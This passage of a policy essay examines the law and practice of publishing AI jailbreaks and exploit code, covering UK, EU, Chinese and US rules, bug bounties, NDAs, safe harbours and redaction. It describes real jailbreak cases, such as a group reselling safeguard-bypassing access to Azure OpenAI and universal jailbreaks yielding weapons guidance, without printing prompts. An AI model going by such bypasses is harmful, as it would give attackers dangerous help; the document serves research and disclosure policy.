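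These questions suit an established product better than new research. A network scanner that thousands of companies use passes them easily, but a proof of concept that a researcher wrote last week has no installed base or commercial seller, whatever its author intended. While the law was going through Parliament, the Home Office suggested that "likely" would mean a 50% test, but Light Blue Touchpaper's *Hacking tool guidance finally appears* criticised the published guidance for never mentioning the figure.

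Jisc, which provides network services to British universities, reports that the supply offence caused at least one website to leave the UK. The site catalogued tools and methods for people who respond to cyberattacks. One website is weak evidence of a general chilling effect, but it does show that the law can affect a defensive publication without a prosecution.

The CPS guidance includes *R v Martin* (2013), in which the defendant pleaded guilty to several computer offences, including one under section 3A, over attacks on the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police, and on two private individuals. The Court of Appeal upheld a two-year sentence. Prosecutors could point to actual attacks, which they could not do against someone who had only published a write-up.

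The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, takes a narrower approach to tools. Article 6 requires members to criminalise producing, selling or distributing passwords, similar access data, and devices, including computer programs, designed or adapted "primarily" for computer crime. The supplier must intend the item to be used for an offence. The article also covers possession with that intent, though countries can opt out of this part. It expressly excludes tools meant for authorised testing or for protecting a system.

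The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which aligns member states' laws on attacks against information systems more closely, uses much of the same wording. Its Article 7, *Tools used for committing offences*, covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for an offence, along with passwords and similar data. Supplying them is a crime only if the supplier acts without right and intends them to be used for an offence, and countries may exclude minor cases. Ireland's version, the *Criminal Justice (Offences Relating to Information Systems) Act 2017*, follows this closely.

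Jisc objected to the word "primarily" when the European Commission proposed it, because the designer's purpose can be impossible to establish and may have little to do with what a later supplier or user wants. Jisc added that attackers have used ordinary network tools to overload systems, and that a test based on design could protect those attackers. The final directive partly addresses this objection by also requiring the supplier to have criminal intent.

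Suppose a researcher in Dublin and another in London each publish the same proof of concept for a flaw that many servers still have. Both hope administrators will use it but expect that some criminals will too. The Dublin researcher lacks the purpose that Irish law requires, but the London researcher might be guilty if they believed criminal use was likely, so the prosecution's case would depend on what "likely" means.

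Britain had to widen its law in one respect to match the directive. According to the official notes on *Section 42* of the Serious Crime Act 2015, the old offence did not fully cover obtaining a tool for use in a crime, so Parliament made it an offence to obtain one intending to use it personally.

Campaigners now want the Computer Misuse Act to protect researchers. In a February 2026 committee debate, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18*, a speaker argued that the act fails to distinguish malicious attackers from professionals who act in the public interest. The CyberUp Campaign, which *Policy Pulse* cites, argues that Britain has fallen behind eight places that protect such work. It counts the United States among them, although researchers can enforce little under the Department of Justice's policy.

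The government has promised a statutory defence. According to Computer Weekly, the May 2026 plans put it in a National Security Bill. The Record reported that month that it would cover only people prosecuted for scanning internet-facing systems. The government repeated the promise in its National Cyber Action Plan on December 9, 2026, but Martin notes in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the plan does not specify who would qualify. A defence limited to scanning would not protect a researcher accused under section 3A of supplying an article.

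### China's rules on publishing vulnerabilities

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, regulate publication directly. They apply to makers of software and hardware and to people who find flaws in their products. A researcher may not publish a vulnerability before the maker has provided a fix. Anyone who thinks earlier publication is necessary must first assess it with the maker and report to two ministries.

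Article 9 also bars researchers from publishing details of flaws in systems that network operators are currently using, and from exaggerating the danger. They must publish the fix or other protective measures together with the flaw. Researchers may therefore explain a flaw once a fix exists. Even then, the article forbids publishing or supplying programs and tools made specifically to exploit vulnerabilities in ways that endanger network security. It is arguable whether this ban covers a proof of concept that a tester could use lawfully.

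Another clause forbids giving details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher can report a flaw in Windows to Microsoft but can't share it privately with a colleague at a German university.

Makers must report a flaw to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. Critics fear the state could use unpatched flaws for its own hacking. In the Log4Shell case, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the flaw and followed the standards of coordinated disclosure by reporting it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

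The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also sets short deadlines, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. According to *Policy Pulse*, from September 11, 2026 manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. These duties apply to manufacturers and do not determine when an independent researcher should publish.

It is doubtful whether China's 2021 rules on security vulnerabilities in network products cover jailbreaks. A regulator could argue that a chatbot is a network product and that a gap in its safeguards is a security vulnerability. But the rules were written with ordinary software flaws in mind, and several of their requirements assume that a fix can close the flaw permanently.

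### US courts on code as speech

A law like China's would be very hard to defend in the United States under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Three cases considered whether that protection covers computer code. Each involved code that expresses an idea to a programmer and also makes a computer do something, though none involved an exploit.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program in the early 1990s and wanted to publish the code and a paper explaining it. The State Department treated encryption as a munition and told him he needed an export licence to publish either. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that source code was protected expression in this setting, because cryptographers use it to communicate precise ideas. The panel also held that the licensing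 scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning that it let officials block speech before publication without adequate limits on their discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never produced a decision.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), law professor Peter Junger wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. Officials allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing code without a licence, but required one for programs in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government could still regulate what the code does, and sent the case back to a lower court.

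*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the most relevant of the three to jailbreaks because it involved a tool for getting past a technical protection. Eric Corley's hacker magazine published an article about DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, and posted the program on its website. Film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in such tools. The trial court ordered the magazine to stop posting DeCSS and to stop knowingly linking to copies elsewhere.

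The Second Circuit upheld the order. It accepted that the program was speech but held that the order targeted the program's ability to decrypt a DVD, not any idea it conveyed. Courts judge such restrictions by a more lenient test, which requires a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a rule that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The order left the magazine free to write about DeCSS.

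Under this reasoning, the difference between describing a bypass and distributing a working one matters legally. A ban on explaining a flaw would restrict speech for its content, which US courts rarely allow. A ban on distributing exploit code would be more likely to survive a court challenge. But *Corley* upheld an order under a statute that specifically bans certain tools, and the CFAA contains no general ban on distributing exploits.

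Even a pure explanation can expose its publisher to legal liability. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended to help criminals. The case shows that intent can matter for prose as it does for tools, though a security researcher who publishes for defenders is in a very different position.

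Jailbreaks are hard to fit into these cases. A jailbreak is usually written in ordinary language, which normally receives the strongest protection, but a reader can paste it into a chatbot and get a result with as little thought as running DeCSS takes. A court could follow *Corley* and consider what the text does, or it could treat the text like any other prose. Under either approach, an article that explains why a class of jailbreaks works, without giving a usable prompt, would be much easier to defend.

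### Export controls on intrusion software

Export law, where Bernstein's dispute began, later affected security research in another way. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, added controls related to "intrusion software". The term covers software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to take data or run outside instructions. Members wanted to restrict the sale of surveillance systems to abusive governments.

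The new entries controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, but not the software itself. They also controlled the "technology" for developing such software, which in export law means technical information. Oddly, a finished exploit could therefore fall outside the controls while a detailed private explanation of how to develop one fell inside them.

Katie Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that renegotiated the controls, writes for Luta Security that their wording inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and could have caused catastrophic delays for defenders. A researcher might have needed a licence before sending details of an exploit to a vendor in another country. Moussouris has campaigned on this issue for years, but later events support her complaint. The US government proposed its own version of the controls in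 2015 and withdrew it after heavy criticism from the security industry, and the Wassenaar members agreed on exemptions in December 2017.

The exemptions apply to technology for vulnerability disclosure and for responding to cyber incidents. Vulnerability disclosure here means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. The definition therefore does not cover a public write-up.

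US export regulations do not apply to most unclassified technology and software that is available to the public, such as on a website, without restrictions on passing it on. Sending a draft to a conference or journal with the aim of publishing it also counts as making it available. The exceptions include some encryption software.

US export law thus puts fewer restrictions on publishing an exploit to the whole world than on sending it privately to one foreign customer. Under the British guidance, by contrast, limiting distribution to a closed, vetted list helps show that the supplier took care. Each approach suits its purpose, since export controls exist to stop selected buyers from getting something others lack, while section 3A is meant to keep criminals from getting it at all.

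The June 2026 order against Fable 5 also used export law, but it restricted access to a model and left publication alone.

### Copyright law and AI red-teaming

The statute under which Corley lost also restricts research. Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research, and the Department of Justice adopted its definition of that term.

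In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to test generative AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour, because they feared that getting past a model's safeguards would count as circumvention. The Register of Copyrights recognised the value of the research but recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress accepted the recommendation. The Register found that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies controlling their own platforms, for example by suspending accounts. An exemption would not have stopped companies from doing this.

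The decision found only that the researchers had failed to show that section 1201 was preventing their work. It left open whether jailbreaking a model is lawful under that section. The decision gives red-teamers some comfort, but less than an exemption would have.

An exemption would also have done little for publication, because the Copyright Office can exempt the act of circumvention but not trafficking in circumvention tools. A researcher could have performed the bypass and explained it, but anyone who distributed a tool for it would have faced the same rule as Corley. The next exemptions are due in 2027, and *Policy Pulse* reports that the research community is asking for one that covers research on AI trustworthiness.

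### Rules for AI developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule on jailbreak write-ups. It is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should make their safeguards robust against jailbreaking and hostile fine-tuning.

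The same chapter asks them to give independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and not to retaliate against these evaluators for their findings or for publishing them. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not using their access in ways that seriously endanger the public and following the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless there are exceptional circumstances, for instance if publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

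This rule covers timing and retaliation but does not specify how much detail a write-up can include. It protects only evaluators who work under the arrangement. The Code does not protect a student who finds a jailbreak at home and posts it, but it does not forbid the post either.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It doesn't address write-ups by outsiders. Its definitions of a critical safety incident mostly require actual harm, so a jailbreak alone doesn't qualify. The law's whistleblower protections cover certain employees who report dangers to the authorities or inside the company, but not outside researchers who publish a bypass.

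SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information that a model outputs if a substantially similar version is already publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. This is a legal test of uplift. If a researcher has put a full exploit on a public website, the definition excludes the risk from a model repeating it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It too regulates large developers and does not address whether a researcher may publish a jailbreak.

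The US executive order of June 2, 2026, created an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. The clearinghouse could help government and industry coordinate fixes. Anthropic's description of it includes no role in deciding what independent researchers may publish.

### Microsoft's case against the sellers of a bypass

Legislators have largely not regulated jailbreaks, but Microsoft has used existing law against people it accuses of selling one. In December 2024, it sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft, the group used stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service, ran software that got past the safeguards, and resold access with instructions for producing harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group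 relied on, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft sued under the CFAA and copyright, trademark and racketeering laws, among others. The stolen credentials made the CFAA claim much more straightforward than it would be against a user who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account. The copyright claim is more relevant to researchers because it relied on the same anti-circumvention statute that the Register had discussed two months earlier, when researchers worried that it might apply to them. The complaint shows that their worry had some basis, though it does not establish that the statute applies to them.

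The group sold its instructions as part of a service that also included the stolen access and the software. A researcher who tests a model through their own account and publishes an explanation isn't selling a service, using stolen access or supplying software. The hard case would be someone who gives away a complete tool without stealing anything. Microsoft's lawsuit offers little guidance on that, because the theft made it much easier to sue.

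### The rules by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction and rule | Explaining a flaw or jailbreak | Supplying code or a tool | Obtaining or possessing a tool | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CFAA | No specific offence | No general ban; trafficking in passwords or similar information is an offence | No offence of mere possession | Unauthorised access, damage, intent to defraud |
| US: export controls | Published information is mostly exempt; private transfers abroad may need a licence | Same | Not covered | Who receives it, and whether it is public |
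| US: copyright law | Not banned | Bans trafficking in circumvention tools | Not banned; using one may be | Whether the safeguard controls access to a copyrighted work |
| California and New York: AI laws | Silent | Silent | Silent | Duties of large developers |
| Britain: section 3A | Covered in principle, as electronic data | Covered | Obtaining for a crime is an offence; possession alone is not | Intent, or belief that criminal use is likely |
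| EU: Directive 2013/40 | Not covered, apart from passwords and similar data | Programs made primarily for an offence | Procurement for criminal use | Design and intent |
| EU: Code of Practice | Approved evaluators may publish, normally after at most 30 business days | Silent | Silent | The developer's commitments |
| Budapest Convention | Not covered, apart from passwords and similar data | Programs made primarily for an offence | Possession with criminal intent, unless a country opts out | Design and intent |
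| China: 2021 rules | Restricted until a fix exists; unclear for jailbreaks | Bans tools made specifically for harmful exploitation | Not covered by the publication rules | Timing, content and recipient |

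## How do researchers report and publish a bypass?

A researcher who finds a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell, whether to accept the developer's terms, how long to wait and how much detail to publish. Decades of practice with ordinary software flaws suggest answers to most of these questions for such flaws, but the answers for a jailbreak depend heavily on which company made the model and what kind of harm the jailbreak enables.

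### Finding somewhere to report it

Companies usually take reports from outsiders through a bug bounty, which pays for valid findings, or a disclosure programme, which accepts them without paying. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers 264 companies that the market-research firm Gartner lists as selling AI products. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid programme, and 8% offered only an email address or similar contact. The remaining 36% had no public channel.

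Only 18% of the companies explicitly mentioned AI risks. A researcher could report a leaked customer database to many of the others, but would have to guess whether they accepted reports of jailbreaks. Companies that build models did better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a reporting channel.

A company that accepts reports about AI may still reject reports of jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues put acceptance at 27% for jailbreaking, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model. Prompt injection is probably accepted more often because it resembles an ordinary security flaw, with an attacker and a separate victim, whereas a jailbreaker gets forbidden answers through their own account. Yet most of the real incidents the researchers examined involved harmful content, which many of these policies exclude, rather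 than technical flaws.

OpenAI (2026) made a similar distinction when it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. The program accepts prompt injections that hijack another person's AI agent at least half the time, but jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and that it can fix with specific steps. A jailbreak that only makes the model rude doesn't qualify. Neither does one that only produces information a search engine would easily find, a rule that serves as a rough test of uplift.

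The survey is more than a year old, but the gaps remain. In August 2026, Gleave and co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and the company formerly called xAI excluded jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they had.

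xAI's bounty rules referred people with model problems to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that companies sometimes ignore such reports because a written record of a danger could later help somebody sue them for negligence. An unanswered email is equally consistent with a small team and a full inbox.

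Google explains its exclusion by saying that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products instead. Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried those tools. One lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but it sends no acknowledgement and has no place to explain the method that produced the answer. The other is a legal complaint form, which warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action.

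Google has a point, because a bounty works best when each valid report leads to a repair, and blocking one jailbreak can leave close variants working. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 partly supports them, though it also wrongly blocked more requests. Even when repairs are slow, that is a much better reason to avoid promising quick ones than to give researchers nowhere to describe the problem.

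The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected company, which is difficult when some have no suitable channel. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's existing coordination process. Gleave and Barton-Cooper call the tool a first step and note that it depends on AI companies choosing to engage.

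### Open and confidential programmes

Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 in July 2026, soon after the model returned to the market. The programme runs on HackerOne, which hosts bounty and disclosure programmes. Its terms differ sharply from those of the biological programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI, which require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

| | Anthropic, cyber | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology |
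|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Anyone | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants |
| What it looks for | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Universal jailbreaks that answer a set of harmful biological questions | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge |
| Highest reward | None | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| NDA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publication | Allowed once the timing is agreed with Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's express consent | The NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
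| Telling other affected developers | Allowed | Not clearly allowed | Not clearly allowed |

Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may say publicly that the biological programme exists and that they take part in it. They need permission to disclose any jailbreak they find, "even resolved ones", or to discuss the test questions, the classifiers or the models. Anthropic may use and publish what they submit indefinitely, so it could publish a participant's discovery while the participant is still barred from writing about it.

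In return, participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with its classifiers running, and permission to attack it. The permission matters because running the same tests through an ordinary account would break the usage policy.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* began in April 2026 as a narrower contest. It offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt, entered in a new chat, got the model to answer all five biological questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward.

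These sums are small compared with what OpenAI pays for other flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports the new maximum for exceptional critical findings in its bug bounty, more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak. Pay matters partly because a finder can sell a jailbreak elsewhere. Anthropic's open cyber programme pays nothing, although Gleave and Barton-Cooper point out that Anthropic has itself warned that a lack of well-paid, legitimate channels could push a malicious researcher toward the black market.

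Researchers can also earn money for bypasses through contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes $300,000 in prizes for tactics that jailbreak leading companies' models.

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal biological jailbreaks, and the company's general bounty policy of May 2026 gives an email address for jailbreaks of any kind. So Gleave and Barton-Cooper go too far, in Anthropic's case, when they say that a researcher who can't get into a biological bounty, or won't sign the NDA, has nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak directly to developers. In the general bounty policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. But the company wrote that policy for flaws in its infrastructure and code, and it puts jailbreaks out of scope, so it is unclear whether somebody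 who emails one can expect the same treatment.

These arrangements are less suited to reports about chemical weapons. Gleave and Barton-Cooper describe both bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but under the companies' own terms, a jailbreak must get the model to answer biological questions. A researcher whose jailbreak works only for chemistry would probably have to ask the company first whether it qualifies.

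### The argument over non-disclosure agreements

Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept that a researcher should not post a powerful jailbreak before the developer can fix it. They object to how much the current NDAs cover and how long they last. Under the older practice of coordinated disclosure, researchers kept quiet for a few months but could still warn other affected companies privately. Someone who reports a jailbreak to one company under the current NDAs may be unable to warn a government or another company whose model has the same weakness.

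The agreements also keep outsiders from learning how many universal jailbreaks a bounty has found or how long the repairs took. The developer grades each submission against a rubric that the researcher never sees, and has some reason to grade low, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

Secrecy of this kind can backfire if it drives researchers away. A researcher who refuses to sign an NDA can still post the jailbreak on X, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper say that many do. They cite critical comments on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's April programme, including one from someone interested in the work but put off by the NDA. Forum comments are poor evidence of how many capable people stay away, but Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has the same objection. She asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is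 wrong with it, especially when they may not be paid.

The case for keeping a bypass secret until it is fixed is strong, and it is stronger for jailbreaks than for software flaws. When a flaw in server software becomes public, administrators can switch the program off or watch for attacks while they wait for a patch, but nobody outside the developer can do much about a jailbreak of a hosted model. Publishing the method early helps attackers immediately and helps everyone else mainly by pressuring the developer to fix it.

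The case for withholding details is weaker after a fix, but it doesn't disappear. A classifier trained on one technique may miss a variant, and other companies' models may still be exposed. The answers a jailbreak produced can also stay dangerous. A software exploit loses much of its value as people install the patch, but accurate instructions for making a pathogen are just as useful to a terrorist after the developer has fixed the jailbreak that produced them. This is a good reason never to publish such answers, but it doesn't seem to justify hiding that the jailbreak existed or how many days the repair took.

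Biological information stays useful for longer, which may also help explain why Anthropic has two sets of terms. Gleave and Barton-Cooper think the difference reflects outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, because Anthropic opened the cyber programme just after the government had shut Fable 5 down. The timing is consistent with their view, but a company under no pressure might still want stricter terms for biology, so the difference in terms doesn't establish Anthropic's motive.

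They propose a narrower agreement covering harmful outputs and full prompts. The researcher could describe the work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period, and could notify governments and other affected developers at any time. Developers would publish their grading rubrics, ideally with the option to appeal to an independent expert, and would accept reports year-round.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them, alert every affected company at once and publish statistics on repairs. This would solve the problem of warning other companies, but the clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many models. A theft from it could be worse than a theft from any one developer, so companies would want to know how it was protected before sending it anything.

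### What the British agencies recommend

In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute published guidance on bounties and unpaid disclosure programmes for safeguard bypasses. The institute's *From bugs to bypasses* presents the guidance as a study of how far cybersecurity methods can reduce the risks of generative AI. According to Professional Security, a trade publication, the guidance draws partly on the institute's experience of judging a Gray Swan contest.

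Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the agencies broadly welcome such programmes but tell developers to prepare for them. They say a developer should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success, and should look for weaknesses and deal with them before inviting the public. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers. The agencies also warn that sorting through reports can take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

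The advice about scope would help with some of the complaints about current bounties, because researchers who knew in advance what counted as a severe jailbreak would have less to argue about afterwards. The agencies took no position on the most disputed point, which is how public and open a programme should be. They listed it as a question that needs more research, along with how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

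### Safe harbours

A researcher may also worry about being banned or sued for testing the model at all. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. That March, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish or sue people who test a system in good faith within stated limits. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI noted that companies' terms barred people from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to national security.

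Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI, against 18% of those that did not. But a safe harbour may give jailbreakers very little protection if the policy excludes jailbreaks.

In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research, which organisations on its platform can adopt. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support the researcher if somebody else takes action. The exemptions matter because a company can close an account much more easily than it can win a lawsuit.

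HackerOne's AI safe harbour covers research into safety bypasses, but companies have to opt in to it. Its older safe harbour, which covers ordinary security research, is on by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI version doesn't add any products or types of flaw to a programme's scope.

HackerOne also recommends that a company should not be the only judge of good faith, and should never withdraw protection retroactively. Anthropic does not follow the first recommendation in its bounty policy of May 2026. It promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith research, but decides "in our sole determination" whether the research qualifies. The policy also requires researchers to avoid threats and to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it. Careful researchers would probably be safe, but those disputing a flaw's severity with the company might not feel safe. Prosecutors could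 also still bring charges, because a company's promise does not bind them.

### How long to wait

Waiting periods for software flaws vary, but researchers can look them up. Certain open-source security mailing lists keep a reported flaw private for at most 14 days, according to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026). When Anthropic finds a flaw in other people's software, it aims to share details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and after 45 days if it is not, though the timing also depends on when a patch comes out.

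Anthropic sets no such deadline for flaws in its own products. In its bounty policy, it supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing, but it also tells them to disclose nothing until they have written confirmation. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. The open cyber programme also leaves timing to be coordinated. Jailbreaks may well take longer to fix than many software flaws, and a company could reasonably ask for extensions, but a deadline with extensions would still give researchers a date to plan around.

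Companies don't always provide a fix. Piao and colleagues cite a team led by Boucher that told the makers of several commercial language models about a flaw the models shared. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not repair their models at the time. A researcher in that position can keep waiting, publish an outline, or publish everything to try to force a repair.

### What exploit developers say they do

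In interviews that usually lasted 45 to 60 minutes, Al Alsadi and colleagues asked 16 people who write proofs of concept for software flaws how they make that choice. They came from five continents and included penetration testers, consultants and in-house security staff. To guard against boasting, the researchers checked many accounts against public vulnerability records, and some participants demonstrated their exploits on screen. The sample was small, entirely male and recruited partly through professional contacts, so it may overrepresent people who are comfortable discussing this work.

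Many of the interviewees limited risk by delaying publication. One publishes only after users have had months to install a patch. Another withholds fully weaponised code for a year or two. A third pointed out that a patch doesn't protect everybody immediately, so even a careful delay leaves some systems exposed.

Others restrict who gets the code. One interviewee sends complete proofs of concept to a national disclosure authority but doesn't want them made public. Another rarely gives working code even to the maker of the faulty product, after hearing of code that appeared online a few days after it was submitted. This person is guarding against a leak through the vendor, which is roughly the reverse of the risk an NDA is meant to address.

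The maker's response often changed what the interviewees released. One tried to report flaws in smart lights, but the company said it wasn't interested. Another reported a flaw to Microsoft, felt ignored and put the script on the web. A patch arrived three days later. This fits the old argument that publishing a flaw forces companies to fix it, although Microsoft may already have been working on the patch.

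Researchers' tone can also affect the outcome. One interviewee avoids mentioning a 90-day deadline in a first message because companies hear it as a threat and may call their lawyers. Coordinated disclosure depends on a deadline that both sides know about, but stating it too early can apparently discourage the cooperation it is meant to support.

Al Alsadi and colleagues conclude that vendor responsiveness is the main influence on disclosure decisions. Sixteen interviews can show how responsiveness affects those decisions, but they can't reliably rank it above money, reputation or fear of the law. Some decisions had little to do with vendors. One interviewee kept a Facebook flaw secret and used it for about two months for personal reasons. Another said they distanced themselves from the work after an exploit their group had built fell into the wrong hands and affected several organisations.

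The study advises companies to acknowledge reports within 48 hours, assign a technical contact and send regular updates. None of its interviews were about jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper's unanswered email suggests that AI developers could use the same advice. Replying promptly costs much less than paying a bounty, and could keep some researchers from publishing early out of anger.

### How much to print

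A researcher usually needs to write both a private report for the developer and a public write-up. The private report has to let the developer repeat the attack, so it contains the full prompts and enough of the results to confirm that they worked. The public write-up has different readers and can leave most of that out.

Suppose a researcher has found a jailbreak that makes a model help attack web servers, and the developer has fixed it. A write-up in the spirit of the narrower agreement that Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose might look like this.

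| Part of the write-up | Keeps | Omits |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and dates of testing | Any confidential test questions |
| Technique | The general type | Prompt wording, order of steps, scripts that automate it |
| Reliability | Number of attempts and successes | Which variations worked best |
| Results | The kind of help the model gave, and an expert's view of its value | The answers, including legible screenshots |
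| Comparison | Whether other models gave the same help without a jailbreak | Names of models that remain exposed |
| Response | Dates of the report, the reply and the fix | Weaknesses that the fix did not cover |

The comparison with other models is easy to forget, but readers need it to judge uplift.

Published statements about recent jailbreaks already follow parts of this pattern. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, public techniques. They give the scale and the general type of method, but don't name the two models or print a prompt. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its release, often within hours. Readers can infer a good deal about the strength of the safeguards from how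 quickly they were bypassed, without learning how to bypass them.

Readers have to take such statements on trust, which is easier when the finding comes from a government institute and the company confirms it. Readers may not believe an unknown researcher who publishes only a success rate, so that researcher is tempted to print the harmful answers as proof.

Soon after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of the model's answers on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, saying a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. The screenshots could not show how much the answers would help an attacker.

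An independent expert could settle more of that question by examining the full results in private and publishing only a judgement. Moussouris did something close to this for the Amazon finding, though Anthropic had chosen her. A clearinghouse could appoint reviewers so that neither side chooses them.

Redaction works poorly for the simplest jailbreaks, because the researcher has to leave out even the general type of technique until the developer fixes the problem. The researcher can still usefully publish the model's name, the success rate, the kind of help the model gave, and when the developer first heard about the jailbreak.

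## Does publishing exploit code lead to more attacks?

Researchers who hold back exploit code mostly do so because they expect attackers to use it. Two decades of data on ordinary software show that attackers target flaws with public code much more heavily than flaws without it, and that attacks tend to come sooner once a flaw is public. It is much less certain how many of those attacks the code causes beyond those a written description would have caused.

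### The Kenna and Cyentia study

The best-known study is Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021). Kenna, which sold software that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, commissioned the study and supplied the data. Cyentia, a research firm, did the analysis. Kenna had an interest in part of the result, because its product relied on the idea that some flaws are much more dangerous than others and that exploit code helps identify them. It is less obvious what Kenna would gain from researchers publishing less.

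The study covers almost 60,000 flaws added to the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, between 2017 and 2020. Scans of 13 million devices and other assets at nearly 500 organisations showed how quickly Kenna's customers fixed the flaws. Attack data came from several sources, including the security company Fortinet, whose devices detect attempts to exploit known flaws. Cyentia counted both proofs of concept and weaponised code as "exploit code", so its results cannot show whether publishing a harmless demonstration is safer than publishing a finished attack.

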